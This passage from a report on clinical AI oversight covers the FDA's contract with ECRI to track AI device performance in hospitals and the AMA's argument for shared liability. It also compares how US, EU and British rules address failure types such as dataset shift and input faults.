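Medicare could check its contractors because it had their records. The FDA has less information about devices in hospitals, and it has hired ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time where clinicians use them. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November 2026. According to Health Data Management, he gave no contract value and named no hospitals. The project may eventually lead to a standard method, but it does not require anyone to use one.

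Schabacker also wants suppliers to provide something like a nutrition label that discloses what is in their products, so a hospital can judge whether the evidence fits its own patients. ONC had decided to abolish a similar label three weeks earlier.

In a brief reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2 November 2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) argues that doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI each have their own responsibilities. It says doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much is outside their control. The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and its brief is not law. But the documented failures mostly support its argument. Ward doctors could not have changed the labels Epic used, and only the hospital could choose the threshold.

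When responsibility is shared, it can still be unclear to a patient who is responsible for a mistake. Suppose a developer trained a sepsis aid on poorly labeled data, a hospital set the alert threshold too high, and a doctor sent a woman home because the aid gave no alert, even though she looked ill. Each could blame the other two. American courts would have to decide who was liable under state law, and they could decide more fairly if the hospital had kept the developer's test results, a log of the alerts and its own reasons for choosing the threshold.

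### Legal duties for each type of failure

In this table, "required" means that a binding duty would make someone look for the problem or report it, even if the law names no particular test. "Recommended" means that official guidance suggests doing so, and "absent" means that no binding duty or official guidance specifically calls for it. The second column applies from 28 December 2026, and the third from the new EU dates.

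| Failure | US medical devices | US decision support outside device law | EU high-risk AI | British post-market rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Recommended: representative, independent test data | Recommended: describe training data and validation | Required: examine data for bias | Absent, unless it shows up in incidents or trends |
| Signal from clinicians' own suspicion | Absent | Recommended: list the inputs and their relevance | Required in part: document where data came from | Absent |
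| Wrong target | Recommended: a reference standard that suits the intended use | Recommended: state the purpose and method | Required: state what the data are meant to measure | Absent |
| Shift after training | Recommended: monitor performance | Absent | Required: provider and deployer monitor | Required: manufacturer looks for trends |
| Input fault | Required: validate software, report dangerous malfunctions | Recommended: show missing or corrupted values | Required: resist errors, use suitable inputs | Required: report serious incidents |
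| Misuse | Required: report serious injuries, including those from user error | Recommended: state intended users and patients | Required: trained overseers with authority | Required in part: report serious incidents caused by confusing design or instructions |

The law is strictest about software faults and injuries, which are also the problems that incident databases record best. It is weakest on scores that came after a doctor had already ordered tests or treatment. None of the four regimes specifically requires a developer to exclude these scores when measuring accuracy. The maker of a model like Epic's first one would therefore be allowed to report only its high AUROC over whole hospital stays.

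The row on shift has a different weakness. A manufacturer can monitor its software everywhere and still not know that one hospital has replaced a scanner, and the hospital, which does know, may not see the scores change. Only the EU Act requires both to monitor, and for diagnostic aids that requirement doesn't begin until August 2028.
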